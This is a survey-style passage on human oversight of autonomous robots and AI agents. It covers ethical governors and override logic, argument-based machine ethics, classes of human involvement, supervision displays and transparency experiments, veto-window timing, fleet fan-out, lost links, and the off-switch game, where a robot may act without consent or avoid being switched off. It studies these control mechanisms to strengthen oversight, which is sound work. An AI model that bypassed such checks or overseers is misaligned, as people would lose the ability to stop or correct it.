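Ronald Arkin designed a well-known version of the constraint step for armed robots. His "ethical governor", software between a robot's planning and its weapons, checks every proposed use of force. It holds prohibitions, mainly from the laws of war, and obligations, from the mission's rules of engagement. The weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor then searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least incidental harm, and blocks the attack if even that harm would be excessive. When it blocks an attack, it shows the operator which constraint was responsible.

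*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a responsibility adviser that makes people accept responsibility explicitly before a mission. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID and the date of their last training, and picks from missions that a superior has already screened. The adviser displays each obligation to use force in plain language, and the operator accepts them one at a time. The explanations must cover why force is necessary, how the robot will identify combatants and how it will match its response to the threat, and they are accompanied by relevant cases from the news. The operator then reviews any prohibitions that have changed since their training, and types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

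The adviser shows the rules in detail, but it can't show evidence about a particular target because the robot hasn't found one yet. Once the mission is under way, the governor grants permission to fire without the operator's approval. The operator is therefore in the loop for launching the mission and, at most, on the loop for each shot.

The operator can override the governor either to stop the weapon or to make it fire. One person can stop it immediately, without reading any explanation first. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must give coded authorisation to make it fire against the governor's decision. The operator must also read and tick off every constraint the attack would violate, and the software immediately reports the override to higher authorities for review. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wise to leave out the override that allows firing,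 so that the system could err only by not firing.

An operator's command to stop the weapon can later allow it to fire. Arkin and colleagues combine the governor and the override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses the governor's output, whatever it is. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the weapon. The target then moves next to a hospital, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still in force, it reverses that change too, and the weapon can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it to every change from "blocked" to "permitted", including changes that nobody requested. A stop command that always blocked the weapon would be safer. Arkin describes something closer to this in Communications of the ACM, where he compares the control to a big red "don't shoot" button.

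Arkin's team prototyped the governor and some of the pre-mission screens in mission-planning software, but only designed the override. In their feasibility test of the adviser, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios taken from real events. In one, fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the adviser correctly displayed both the obligation to attack them and the prohibition on attacking near cultural property. In the other, taken from a video, a helicopter pilot was told to kill a wounded man, and the adviser displayed the obligations towards prisoners.

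This showed that the software could find the right text for those two missions, but not that operators understand it. Operators given a series of boxes to tick can easily approve a request without really checking it. Arkin and colleagues were still studying whether the advice makes people follow the laws of war more closely. Arkin later told Robohub that his group had developed another version of the governor for health care, to help manage relationships such as those between patients and caregivers.

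### Explanation by argument

Arkin's constraints come with explanatory text written in advance. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) wanted to derive the explanation from the decision itself. Their example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients and sometimes has to recharge. A patient may call for anything from a glass of water to a resuscitation. Patients can't tell the robot how urgent a call is, because they might exaggerate, so it has to rely on probabilities.

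The analysis begins with an ideal robot that knows everything. A "deontic filter", named after the philosophical term for what one ought to do, removes every option that the highest-ranking applicable principle forbids. If the robot is called to an urgent task, the filter leaves only answering the call. If the task is minor and the battery could not cover both the task and the trip back to the charger, the filter leaves only charging. Otherwise it leaves both options, and the robot picks whichever serves its goals better.

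A robot that does not know what the patient wants cannot apply this filter. Baum and colleagues therefore have it construct an argument for each situation that might be real and each principle that would apply there. An argument's strength is the probability of the situation multiplied by the importance of the principle. The robot adds up the arguments for each option, adds the option's expected usefulness for its ordinary goals, and takes the highest total:

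score of an option = sum of (probability × importance) + expected usefulness

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that the call is a resuscitation and a 95% chance that it is a minor task beyond the battery's range. Saving a life has an importance of 100, and keeping enough charge has an importance of 10. Answering then scores 5 (5% of 100) and charging scores 9.5 (95% of 10), so if the two are equally useful otherwise, the robot goes to charge. If saving a life had an importance of 200, answering would score 10 and the robot would answer the call. The stored arguments form a graph in which a doctor could find the 5%, the 100 and the principle behind each, and object to any of them.

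Baum and colleagues concede that this method cannot guarantee that the robot will always attempt a rescue. They say it suits many settings, but that lethal weapons and other dangerous systems need a filter that overrides everything else. Their claim that the robot's behaviour will always be justifiable is too strong, because a justification is no better than the weights it uses. Whether the scores are added or multiplied can also decide the outcome. In one of their examples, which adds them, an option with a moral score of 18 and a usefulness score of 3 beats an option that scores 10 on both, by 21 to 20. Multiplying the scores would reverse the result, 54 to 100.

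The graph would give an approver the options, the principles, the possible situations and their probabilities, which is much of what a request needs. But the 2019 robot doesn't wait for anyone's consent, and the framework was a formal sketch that nobody had built. Baum and colleagues also left open how to extract a useful explanation from the graph. This gap is serious because a rescue leader with twenty minutes needs the two or three situations that would change her answer, and just ten unknown yes-or-no facts would produce 1,024 situations, each with its own arguments.

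Later work has turned parts of the idea into software. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes generating the filter from an explicit, ranked set of reasons, which the robot would improve with feedback from a "moral judge". *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a first working version, in which the judges were rule-based programs rather than people.

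*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a module that reasons about what is permissible, a module that chooses actions, and a guard that blocks forbidden ones. An adviser, who may be human, corrects the system by telling it which action was wrong, why, and what it should have done. The rescue leader could refuse a lift in the same way, and a reason such as "the slab is holding up a wall" would then count against similar lifts elsewhere.

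Their example is a therapy chatbot. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves, and the chatbot does nothing because a rule keeps the patient's location private. The adviser replies that it should have reported the danger, and the chatbot adds a rule that takes priority over privacy. If the patient also asks it not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with one about following patients' wishes, and neither has priority. The design then leaves the choice to the module that picks actions, which may be an opaque neural network. The harm could be irreversible and the value judgement is disputed, which are both good reasons to ask a person instead. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations and are building a full one. They plan to study how well it incorporates advice from real overseers.

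### One answer or many

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human involvement by what a person's answers can change. They borrow the theory of computation's idea of an oracle machine, a computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. They treat the person as the oracle, without assuming that the person's answers are right or even consistent. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and stopping the machine does not count as a result.

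This gives three kinds of arrangement, which they illustrate with a route planner:

- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it continue or stop it. The planner shows a single route, which the driver can take or ignore.
- In endpoint action, the machine asks one real question, and the answer is the result. The driver picks one of several routes.
- In involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real question, possibly without any fixed limit. The driver wants to visit a sibling, and after several questions the planner may suggest taking the train.

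By this measure, a person who is given only "Approve" and "Refuse" buttons is doing trivial monitoring, even if the robot can do nothing without approval. Baum and Laux would call the same person a gate, and therefore in the loop. The two classifications are compatible because Baum and Laux's gate test is based on whether the action depends on the person, while Chiodo and colleagues consider whether the person can shape it. The rescue leader moves up to endpoint action if she can choose between lifting, drilling and waiting, and to involved interaction if her questions and amendments make the robot work out new options.

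Asking a person more questions doesn't necessarily give them more influence. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a developer could ask pointless questions or ignore the answers. Their formal categories also don't account for human limits. For example, twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from about a million options, but a person could manage only the questions.

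One argument is that a long exchange between human and machine is usually better than a single human decision at the end, but unavoidably trades clear legal responsibility for explainability. Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so the process is easier to explain. But each answer also affects the questions that follow, so it becomes hard to establish which human or machine contribution caused a harm. A single decision makes responsibility clearer but leaves the machine's reasoning hidden.

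Chiodo and colleagues' own cases suggest that short exchanges do not make responsibility clear. The German company SCHUFA calculated credit scores, which banks used to decide who got a loan. The banks formally made the final decision, but the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision because the banks relied on it so heavily. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and liability fell on the employee at the wheel, who was supposed to monitor the car but was warned only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Chiodo and colleagues regard this as scapegoating. The simple arrangement made it easy to find someone to blame without establishing who was responsible.

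A short chain can also leave nobody responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) analyses a nuclear launch that needs a president's authorisation and then two officers to turn their keys. It counts a person as responsible for an outcome only if they had a way to prevent it. If the president authorises the launch and at least one officer does not turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. A better record would not close this responsibility gap, because everyone's choices are already visible. The same gap could arise if a rescue robot needed two approvals for a lift and a survivor died because the lift never happened.

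Long exchanges with a machine do not always prevent courts from assigning liability. Chiodo and colleagues describe British cases about workers who had inhaled asbestos at several firms and developed a fatal cancer. Doctors could not tell which firm's asbestos had caused it, so the courts held firms liable for materially increasing the risk, sometimes in proportion to the time the worker had spent at each. Chiodo and colleagues suggest similar reasoning for harm that follows a long exchange with a machine, which would let courts assign liability without establishing what went wrong.

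The other half of the trade-off is also doubtful, because one request can include a lot of explanation. The leader learns more from the table for slab 14 than she would from answering twenty questions about her preferences. Chiodo and colleagues are right that long exchanges make causes harder to trace, but their formal model doesn't prove that every design must trade one benefit for the other. A team can reduce the conflict by recording what each person saw and answered, and deciding beforehand who is responsible for which question.

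### Approving a plan or a class of actions

The leader cannot answer a full request for every brick. She can instead approve a class of actions in advance, for example by letting the robot remove any loose piece under 20 kg from one part of the building until 16:00. Because there is no particular brick to show her yet, the request must cover how the robot decides that a piece is loose, how often it is wrong and what will make it stop. Arkin's adviser asks for approval of this kind. The leader is in the loop when she approves the class, but for each brick she is only a supervisor, or out of the loop if she can't see the robot in time to stop it.

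*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such an advance approval should contain. It is about software agents that carry out long tasks, but the same contents suit a robot. The person specifies the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the wider considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the triggers for handing a decision back. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether they see why something is important, but Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on this with an AI agent, so the person must make those reasons explicit from the start.

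Actions that are each reasonable can together cause harm, and approving them one at a time would also miss this. In the paper's main example, a research leader lets an agent handle her correspondence. Each meeting it declines is reasonable to decline, because the slot has gone or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them, which she would never have agreed to. Similarly, the rescue robot could remove bricks that are each light, loose and safe to remove, but that together prop up a wall. An approval for a class of actions therefore needs limits on the total as well as on each action, such as a maximum weight removed before somebody inspects the wall, or a sensor that halts the work if the wall starts to lean.

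Baum and colleagues expect the first version of the instructions to be incomplete, and an expiry date is a simple way to make sure the person revises them. They also hold that the person must answer for the results even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. That is reasonable for the leader who set no limit on the total, but harder to accept if the manufacturer never told her how often the robot mistakes a supporting brick for a loose one.

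A plan is different again, because its later steps depend on what the earlier ones reveal. If the leader approves drilling, looking and lifting together at 14:00, she approves the lift before anyone has seen what the slab supports, which the drilling is meant to reveal. She can instead approve the first two steps and decide on the lift later. The robot then drills, inserts the camera and returns to its safe state, and at 14:25 it sends a new request with the picture attached.

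## How supervision works and what the display must show

Unlike a robot that needs approval, a supervised robot does not stop and wait, so its supervisor has to notice a problem, identify it and act before the veto window closes. Suppose a drone is inspecting a flood bank, flying at 15 metres per second just above the footpath, while a supervisor in an office follows it on a screen. A walker steps onto the path ahead, but the drone's software classifies the walker as a shadow, and the drone does not slow down.

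### From first warning to safe state

The drone follows its route and reports its position, speed, battery level and next marker, and sends live video. Once the walker is on the path, the route is no longer safe, but the supervisor learns this only by noticing the shape in the video or an alert. They must then recognise that the shape is a person the drone is about to hit, and decide whether to stop the drone, make it climb or turn it back. Their command travels over the radio link, and the drone brakes and hovers, which is its safe state.

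A feature that helps with one of these steps may not help with the next. A flashing border gets the supervisor's attention without telling them what is wrong, and a sharp picture of the shape helps only if they are looking at it. A single "hold" button saves time because the supervisor can stop the drone first and then choose whether to climb or turn back. Taking over with a joystick is slower because, as Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *FleetScape*, a pilot has to translate the movement they want into a control input that matches the direction the drone is facing.

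The supervisor also needs confirmation that the drone has stopped, because for a second or two a command the radio dropped looks the same on the screen as one the drone is about to obey. The hover is safe only while the battery lasts, so the display should show how much hover time is left and what the drone will do afterwards. The drone should stay where it is until the supervisor releases it, even if the shape disappears from its camera.

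### Intentions and the next irreversible step

Every status reading looks normal as the drone approaches the walker, because the danger is in what the drone will do next. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen. A display of present status helps with perceiving, but the supervisor must work out the rest from speed and distance. If the map also has a line showing where the drone will be over the next ten seconds, the supervisor doesn't have to calculate its path.

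If the screen shows a drone's complete plan as forty markers, the supervisor cannot tell which steps are irreversible. The next irreversible step might be releasing a package, flying too far to return on the remaining battery, or passing the last point where the drone can brake before reaching a walker. The display should name that step and count down to it, so the supervisor knows when the veto window closes and can leave reversible steps alone. For example, a wrong turn over an empty field wastes a minute of battery, and the supervisor can correct it later.

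Engineers who design human–robot teams often ask for observability, predictability and directability together. Predictability means that people can rely on what the robot will do when they plan their own actions. If the drone always stops for a shape it cannot identify, its supervisor can safely look away for longer. Directability means that a person can change what the robot does. Without a working stop command, a supervisor can only watch, even with an excellent display. Commands must be predictable too, since a "hold" button that sometimes makes the drone hover and sometimes makes it land is dangerous to press over water.

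### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known account of what a display should contain. It adapts Endsley's theory to describe what an autonomous machine shows its operator. It defines transparency as an interface's ability to let an operator understand the machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model has three levels, which the table applies to the drone.

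| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Flying at 15 m/s. Continuing along the path to marker 9. |
| 2 | The reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them | Shape ahead labelled "shadow". Route must stay close to the bank. |
| 3 | Predicted results, chance of success or failure, and uncertainty | Reaches the shape in 8 s. 40% chance that it is solid. |

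The levels are different kinds of information, and a display doesn't have to supply all of them in order. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. On the flood bank, "Continuing, 40% chance of collision in 8 s" gives the supervisor enough reason to press "hold", and she can find out afterwards why the software detected a shadow. The leader of the earthquake rescue had twenty minutes to choose between plans, so the robot's reasoning was worth reading.

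Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase an operator's workload, though less so if the machine did the predicting for the operator. They also did not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, because a display that reveals an unreliable machine should lower it. Higher trust is therefore a good result in an experiment only if the machine is reliable.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) puts planned actions at level 3 of transparency, whereas Chen's model puts them at level 1. A manufacturer following the newer version could therefore advertise "level 1 transparency" for a display that doesn't show what the drone is about to do. Li and colleagues also address when and how to communicate. They recommend explaining reasons and predictions while people are planning, and giving short cues while the machine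 carries out the plan, especially when time is short. They apply this conceptual scheme to three scenarios but do not test it on operators.

### What the experiments found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an early experiment in which participants gave orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a main plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and in three of the eight the software was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander intended. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not. In earlier research, better performance had come with increases in both.

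The finding on workload has not held in every study. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, list studies in which transparency lowered workload, raised it or made little difference. Their own experiments, in which they explained to people which results a machine was programmed to prefer, suggest one reason. Workload rose with the complexity of the explanation, and two displays at the same "level" of transparency can differ a great deal in complexity.

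A research group at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of experiments on a similar task. Participants see a map with two unmanned vehicles and choose the better one for a mission, based on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and visibility to an enemy. Rain, traffic and other factors affect these measures. Software recommends a vehicle and is wrong about one time in five.

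*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of recommendations separately from that of the information explaining them. The 142 students were given no extra information, a graph of the software's final scores, or a graph that also showed how the software had calculated them. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89%. The extra information raised accuracy only when it came with a recommendation, but the difference between its effects with and without one was not statistically significant. Students were slightly better at spotting errors in the information when they had no recommendation (94% against 93%).

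The fuller graph was also quicker to use than the final scores alone. Correct decisions took an average of 15.7 seconds with the scores and their calculation, compared with 19.9 seconds with only the scores. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols in the fuller version. Correct decisions were still fastest with no extra information, at 14.2 seconds.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would use explanations better if they could choose when to see them. Students asked for the detailed display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission looked hard, but it did not make them more accurate. When the displays were fixed, the detailed one did not significantly improve students' overall ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment (73 and 88 students). In the first experiment, students with the detailed display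 accepted correct advice more often (92% of the time against 88%), but they also became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, the detailed display made people faster and more accurate, with lower workload and higher trust. But accuracy improved because people accepted correct advice more often, not because they got better at rejecting wrong advice.

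That is a poor result for supervision, because supervisors are there to catch the machine's mistakes. The mistakes were probably hard to catch because, when the software overlooked a factor, the participant had to notice that a symbol on the map was missing from the graph. The drone's display has the same weakness if it marks only the obstacles the software has recognised. The supervisor needs the raw video next to the software's labels, and a mark on any shape the software has dismissed.

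Showing people how confident the machine is may not make their decisions more accurate. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment, participants saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. Explaining the advice made their decisions faster and more accurate, but the confidence labels did not improve accuracy. Two labels convey little information. A probability attached to a particular danger may do better, but designers cannot assume that it will.

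All of these experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about supervisors, because no participant had to notice a problem in a machine that was already moving. Participants chose between plans, and no vehicle set off while they decided, so their role was closer to that of an approver. In Gegoff's study, they had up to a minute for each decision.

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, studied a task closer to live supervision. One operator watched four groups of 200 simulated drones search a city for the best sites, and could influence which site each group chose. One display showed all 800 drones, and the other showed each group as a single symbol with its state and the support for each site. Operators got better results with the simpler display, and the gap between operators of different abilities narrowed. Nobody can read 800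 positions, so the display with less data was more transparent for this task. The simpler display would not suit a supervisor who had to stop one particular drone.

### Directing attention

People who watch reliable machines for long periods miss things, even when the display shows them, so a robot may have to draw attention to what has changed. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) builds this into a programming language for machines that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the original language, the machine deleted a task when it could do nothing more with it, so nobody could tell whether the task had succeeded or failed. The new version marks each task as pending, active, succeeded or failed.

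It also estimates progress by counting steps. A drone on the third of four steps is shown as 75% finished. If that step fails and the drone switches to the second step of a five-step plan, the figure falls to 40%. A supervisor who sees the number drop knows that something has gone wrong. But the estimate ignores how long each step takes, so a drone shown as 75% finished may still have most of its flight ahead.

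To direct attention, the designers list the situations that a person must hear about. In the worked example, a drone with a faulty sensor returns to base, while one with a faulty engine lands where it is and sends its position to a human teammate. Archibald and colleagues used software to check every state their model could reach, and confirmed that after landing the drone always takes on the task of sending the message. They did not test whether a person would notice it. Because the message comes after the landing, it helps someone retrieve the drone but gives them no chance to veto the landing place.

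Vibration can alert a person whose eyes are busy. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, gave 18 people a vest that buzzed on the side a hazard was coming from. The participants monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it at 15 metres per second. They rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone, and reported no extra workload. Monitoring the drone was harder than monitoring the car, since hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight positions on the ground.

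The experiment does not show that the vest saved time, though it might well do so. Participants observed and reported hazards but did not have to stop anything, and they scored their own awareness. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which their rating scale was more closely associated with people's confidence than with their knowledge.

An alert can also advise the supervisor what to do. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) describes RAVEN, a system for people supervising groups of drones in emergencies. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play three advisers: a Safety Controller, an Ethical Governor and a Regulatory Auditor. When conditions change significantly, such as when the wind rises to 22 miles per hour, the model selects the relevant advisers, writes advice from each based on published standards, and condenses it into a couple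 of sentences. Unlike Arkin's ethical governor, these advisers cannot block anything.

Hernandez and Cleland-Huang refined the system on 15 invented situations and then tested it on three new ones, including one in which a drone had five minutes of battery left and could land only on a neighbour's lawn. The right advisers responded and kept to their subjects. In one situation, the Ethical Governor recommended turning the cameras off to protect privacy, while the Regulatory Auditor recommended keeping them on for the record. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang see this disagreement as a strength because it exposes a real conflict, but it also makes the supervisor's decision harder without allowing more time for it.

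Some of the advice was hard to use. It included raw variable names, and one message told the supervisor to "frequently" check a battery that was 80% full. The researchers judged the advisers on relevance, scope and agreement, not speed, and they say they cannot claim the system is useful without a user study. It might help with the lawn, where there are minutes to spare, but on the flood bank the walker would be hurt before the supervisor finished reading the advice.

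Anything that draws attention to one drone takes attention away from the others. In an early version of the FleetScape display, selecting a drone made the map centre on it, rotate and follow it. Pilots could take control faster but lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom. Alerts can also draw attention away from other information. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that suggests useful actions to a person running a simulated search and rescue with several drones. When the drones' alerts and the suggestions appeared in separate tabs, operators felt pressed to answer the alerts and often missed important suggestions. The researchers put both in one list, in different colours. The finished adviser improved the teams' results.

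### The time test

A supervisor has a real veto only if the whole intervention fits inside the veto window:

delay to the supervisor + noticing + understanding + deciding + delay to the robot + stopping ≤ veto window

For this sum, the window runs from when the robot's sensors detect the danger to when the harm occurs, and the time the robot takes to stop counts as one of the delays.

A drone's camera picks up the shape of a walker 120 m ahead. At 15 m/s, the drone will reach the walker in 8 s. Suppose the picture takes 0.5 s to reach the supervisor, who needs 2 s to notice the shape, 4 s to understand it and 1 s to decide. The command takes another 0.5 s to reach the drone, so the drone would start to brake just as it reached the walker. Braking takes 1.5 s, which brings the total to 9.5 s, so the supervisor's veto can't stop the drone in time.

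| Change to the design | Window | Total delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 s | 9.5 s | 1.5 s too late |
| Fly at 10 m/s | 12 s | 9.5 s | 2.5 s to spare |
| Detect the shape and raise the alert at 180 m | 12 s | 9.5 s | 2.5 s to spare |
| Display the predicted collision, cutting understanding to 2 s | 8 s | 7.5 s | 0.5 s to spare |
| Hold for any uncertain shape until the supervisor clears it | No deadline for the supervisor | Any | The drone stops by itself |

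Flying slower is the most dependable change because it doesn't rely on better sensors or a quicker supervisor, and a slower drone also stops sooner. However, the inspection takes 50% longer. An earlier alert needs a camera that can detect a person at 180 m, and may produce more false alarms. The better display passes the test so narrowly that it would fail with a distracted supervisor.

If the drone holds at each uncertain shape, the supervisor becomes an approver, and the drone hovers until they respond. This protects the walker only if the software flags the shape as uncertain. A drone that classifies the walker as a shadow with 99% confidence will fly on. But if the drone also stops for every real shadow, the supervisor will soon start clearing them without looking.

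The delays in the sum must be measured, and averages are not good enough. If 9.5 s were the average, a large share of interventions would take longer. A safer test uses a time that supervisors beat in, say, 95 cases out of 100, measured while they are tired and have other drones to watch. The students in Gegoff's study took 14 to 20 seconds to make a correct choice between two vehicles, with the problem already in front of them. An 8-second window is too short for a supervisor who has to weigh alternatives like that. In Wang and colleagues' drone scenario, hazards started about 50 m from a hovering drone and approached at 15 m/s, which left about 3.3 seconds. At that range, the realistic choices are an automatic stop or limits set beforehand.

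Prediction can make up for some of the delay in the radio link. Roundtree and colleagues describe earlier research in which operators guided a group of robots over a slow link. With a display that showed each robot's predicted position 20 seconds ahead, they performed as well as operators with no delay. This works only for motion that the software can predict, so it would not have shown the walker stepping onto the path.

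### How many robots one person can supervise

Employers usually want one person to watch several robots. Researchers call the number a person can manage "fan-out", and they usually estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with a robot that needs it.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

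If a drone can fly for 120 s without attention and then needs 20 s of it, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1, or seven drones per supervisor. While one drone flies unattended, the supervisor has time to attend to six others for 20 s each.

Seven drones at 20 seconds each fill the whole 140-second cycle, so the supervisor has no time to look over the fleet. The formula also applies only if the drones need attention one at a time, but a gust of wind might disrupt all seven at once.

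Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise drones, corrected the estimate to allow for waiting. A drone may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, because they need time to reorient themselves after switching, or because they have not realised that it needs them. The correction adds this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

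If each drone waits 10 s on average, the fan-out falls from seven to five, and with a 40 s wait it falls to three. The wait tends to grow with fleet size, so a manager cannot assume that a wait measured with two drones will be the same with seven.

Even the corrected figure measures how many drones one person can keep working, not how many they can stop in time. A drone that needs a new route can hover for 20 s without harm. But if the supervisor has just begun a 20-second task with one drone when another is 8 s from hitting a walker, they may not see the alert before the collision. A fleet of seven could therefore be productive while the supervisor's veto over each drone is useless much of the time. For urgent dangers, either the alert must interrupt whatever the supervisor is doing, or the drones must stop by themselves.

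Studies with people differ widely on how many robots one person can supervise. Xu and colleagues asked six professional pilots to supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a headset that displayed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, and answered questions during the missions that measured how much they knew about what was happening. They could supervise between five and ten drones while keeping track of the mission. With more, they stopped following the fleet and reacted to alerts, so they depended on the software to recognise trouble. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and the missions assumed careful planning in a stable setting.

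Barr and colleagues cite research on more demanding control tasks, in which operators worked well with two drones but even experienced operators struggled with three. The large differences between studies fit the formula, because a drone on a planned inspection route needs far less attention than one whose operator must examine every suspected survivor. Roundtree's operators could oversee 800 drones because they influenced four group decisions and didn't control individual drones.

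### When contact is lost

If the radio link fails, the supervisor gets no reports and the drone gets no commands. Until contact returns, the drone follows the instructions it was given before the flight. Choosing those instructions is anticipatory supervision, and no single choice is safe everywhere. A drone that hovers over the footpath will eventually run out of battery there. Flying straight home might take it across a road, and landing at once could put it in the river. If it carries on with the inspection, it flies towards the walker and nobody can stop it. The supervisor may need to set a different rule for each stretch of the route.

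The drone also has to detect that the link is lost. It can monitor a regular signal from the control station, but the designer must choose how many seconds the signal can be missing before the drone reacts. With a 3 s limit, the drone flies 45 m before it reacts, but a much shorter limit makes it stop for every brief dropout.

A supervisor can be slow to notice that the link to a drone has failed, because a frozen picture looks like the view from a hovering drone. The display should therefore show the age of the latest report and make old data look different from new. The failure is harder to spot when the drone can still send but no longer receive, because the video keeps moving and every reading looks normal, even though the "hold" button does nothing. The control station can detect this by sending regular test messages and warning the supervisor when the drone does not acknowledge one.

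Predictability is the only one of the three properties that remains after a complete loss of contact. A supervisor who knows the rule for each stretch can work out roughly where the drone is and warn people nearby. While the link still works, the display can help by showing the route the drone would take if the link failed at that moment. Archibald's drone with the faulty engine sends its position after it lands, but a drone with no radio cannot, so whoever looks for it will depend on the predicted route.

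A command delayed by a lost link can be dangerous when it arrives. Suppose the supervisor pressed "resume" just before the link dropped, and the command reaches the drone two minutes later, when a group of schoolchildren is on the path. Commands need an expiry time for the same reason that approvals do. After reconnecting, the drone should stay in its safe state until the supervisor has seen where it is, what it did while out of contact and what it will do next.

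One failure can affect a whole fleet. If seven drones share a transmitter and it fails, the supervisor loses contact with all of them at once. Even if each drone has a safe route home, they can collide above the landing site unless someone has assigned them different heights or arrival times.

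## How a robot decides when to ask a person

The rescue robot that needs consent near a possible survivor and the drone that hovers when it can't identify a shape both work alone most of the time but sometimes stop to ask a person. To decide when a robot should ask, designers can list the actions that always need consent, have it ask whenever its uncertainty passes a set threshold, or have it estimate whether an answer would be useful enough to justify asking.

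| Trigger | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | Anyone can check it in advance, and it applies even when the robot is confident | Misses dangers that nobody listed, and produces requests about harmless cases |
| Threshold on uncertainty | Catches unclear cases that nobody listed | Misses confident mistakes, and treats trivial and serious actions alike |
| Estimated value of asking | Takes account of the stakes and of how good the overseer's judgement is | Needs numbers that are hard to obtain |

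Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, expects a person in the loop both to catch mistakes and to be accountable for harm. The robot's uncertainty and the value of a person's answer matter only for catching mistakes. If a fire service wants a named officer to be accountable for every demolition, the robot has to ask even when it is almost certain, so demolition belongs on a list of actions that always require a person's approval.

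### What an answer is worth

Suppose a robot is clearing the house of a man who has moved into care, and it finds a box of old papers. There is a 90% chance they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10. There is a 10% chance the family wants them, in which case throwing them out is worth −60. Leaving the box alone is worth 0. The robot can also send a photograph to the man's daughter and wait for her answer.

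Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this kind of choice. Their robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to them. Call that value U, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Being switched off is worth 0, so the robot's prospects are:

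without a judge: max(E[U], 0)

with a perfect judge: E[max(U, 0)]

Without a judge, the robot has to make one choice that covers every possibility, so its expected value is the larger of 0, for not acting, and the average value of acting. A perfect judge knows which possibility is real and lets the robot act only when the outcome would be good, so bad outcomes count as 0 and good ones keep their full value. The expected value with a perfect judge is therefore never lower than without one. For the box, acting alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, and a perfect judge raises this to 0.9 × 10 = 9 by preventing an expected loss of 6.

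If a robot has any doubt about whether an action is good or bad, even if it is 99% confident, waiting for a person who always judges correctly is strictly better than deciding alone. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and it does worse by waiting if the person might be wrong.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. To allow for poor judgement, they modelled a person who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. With a bell-shaped distribution for the robot's belief about U, the benefit of waiting becomes:

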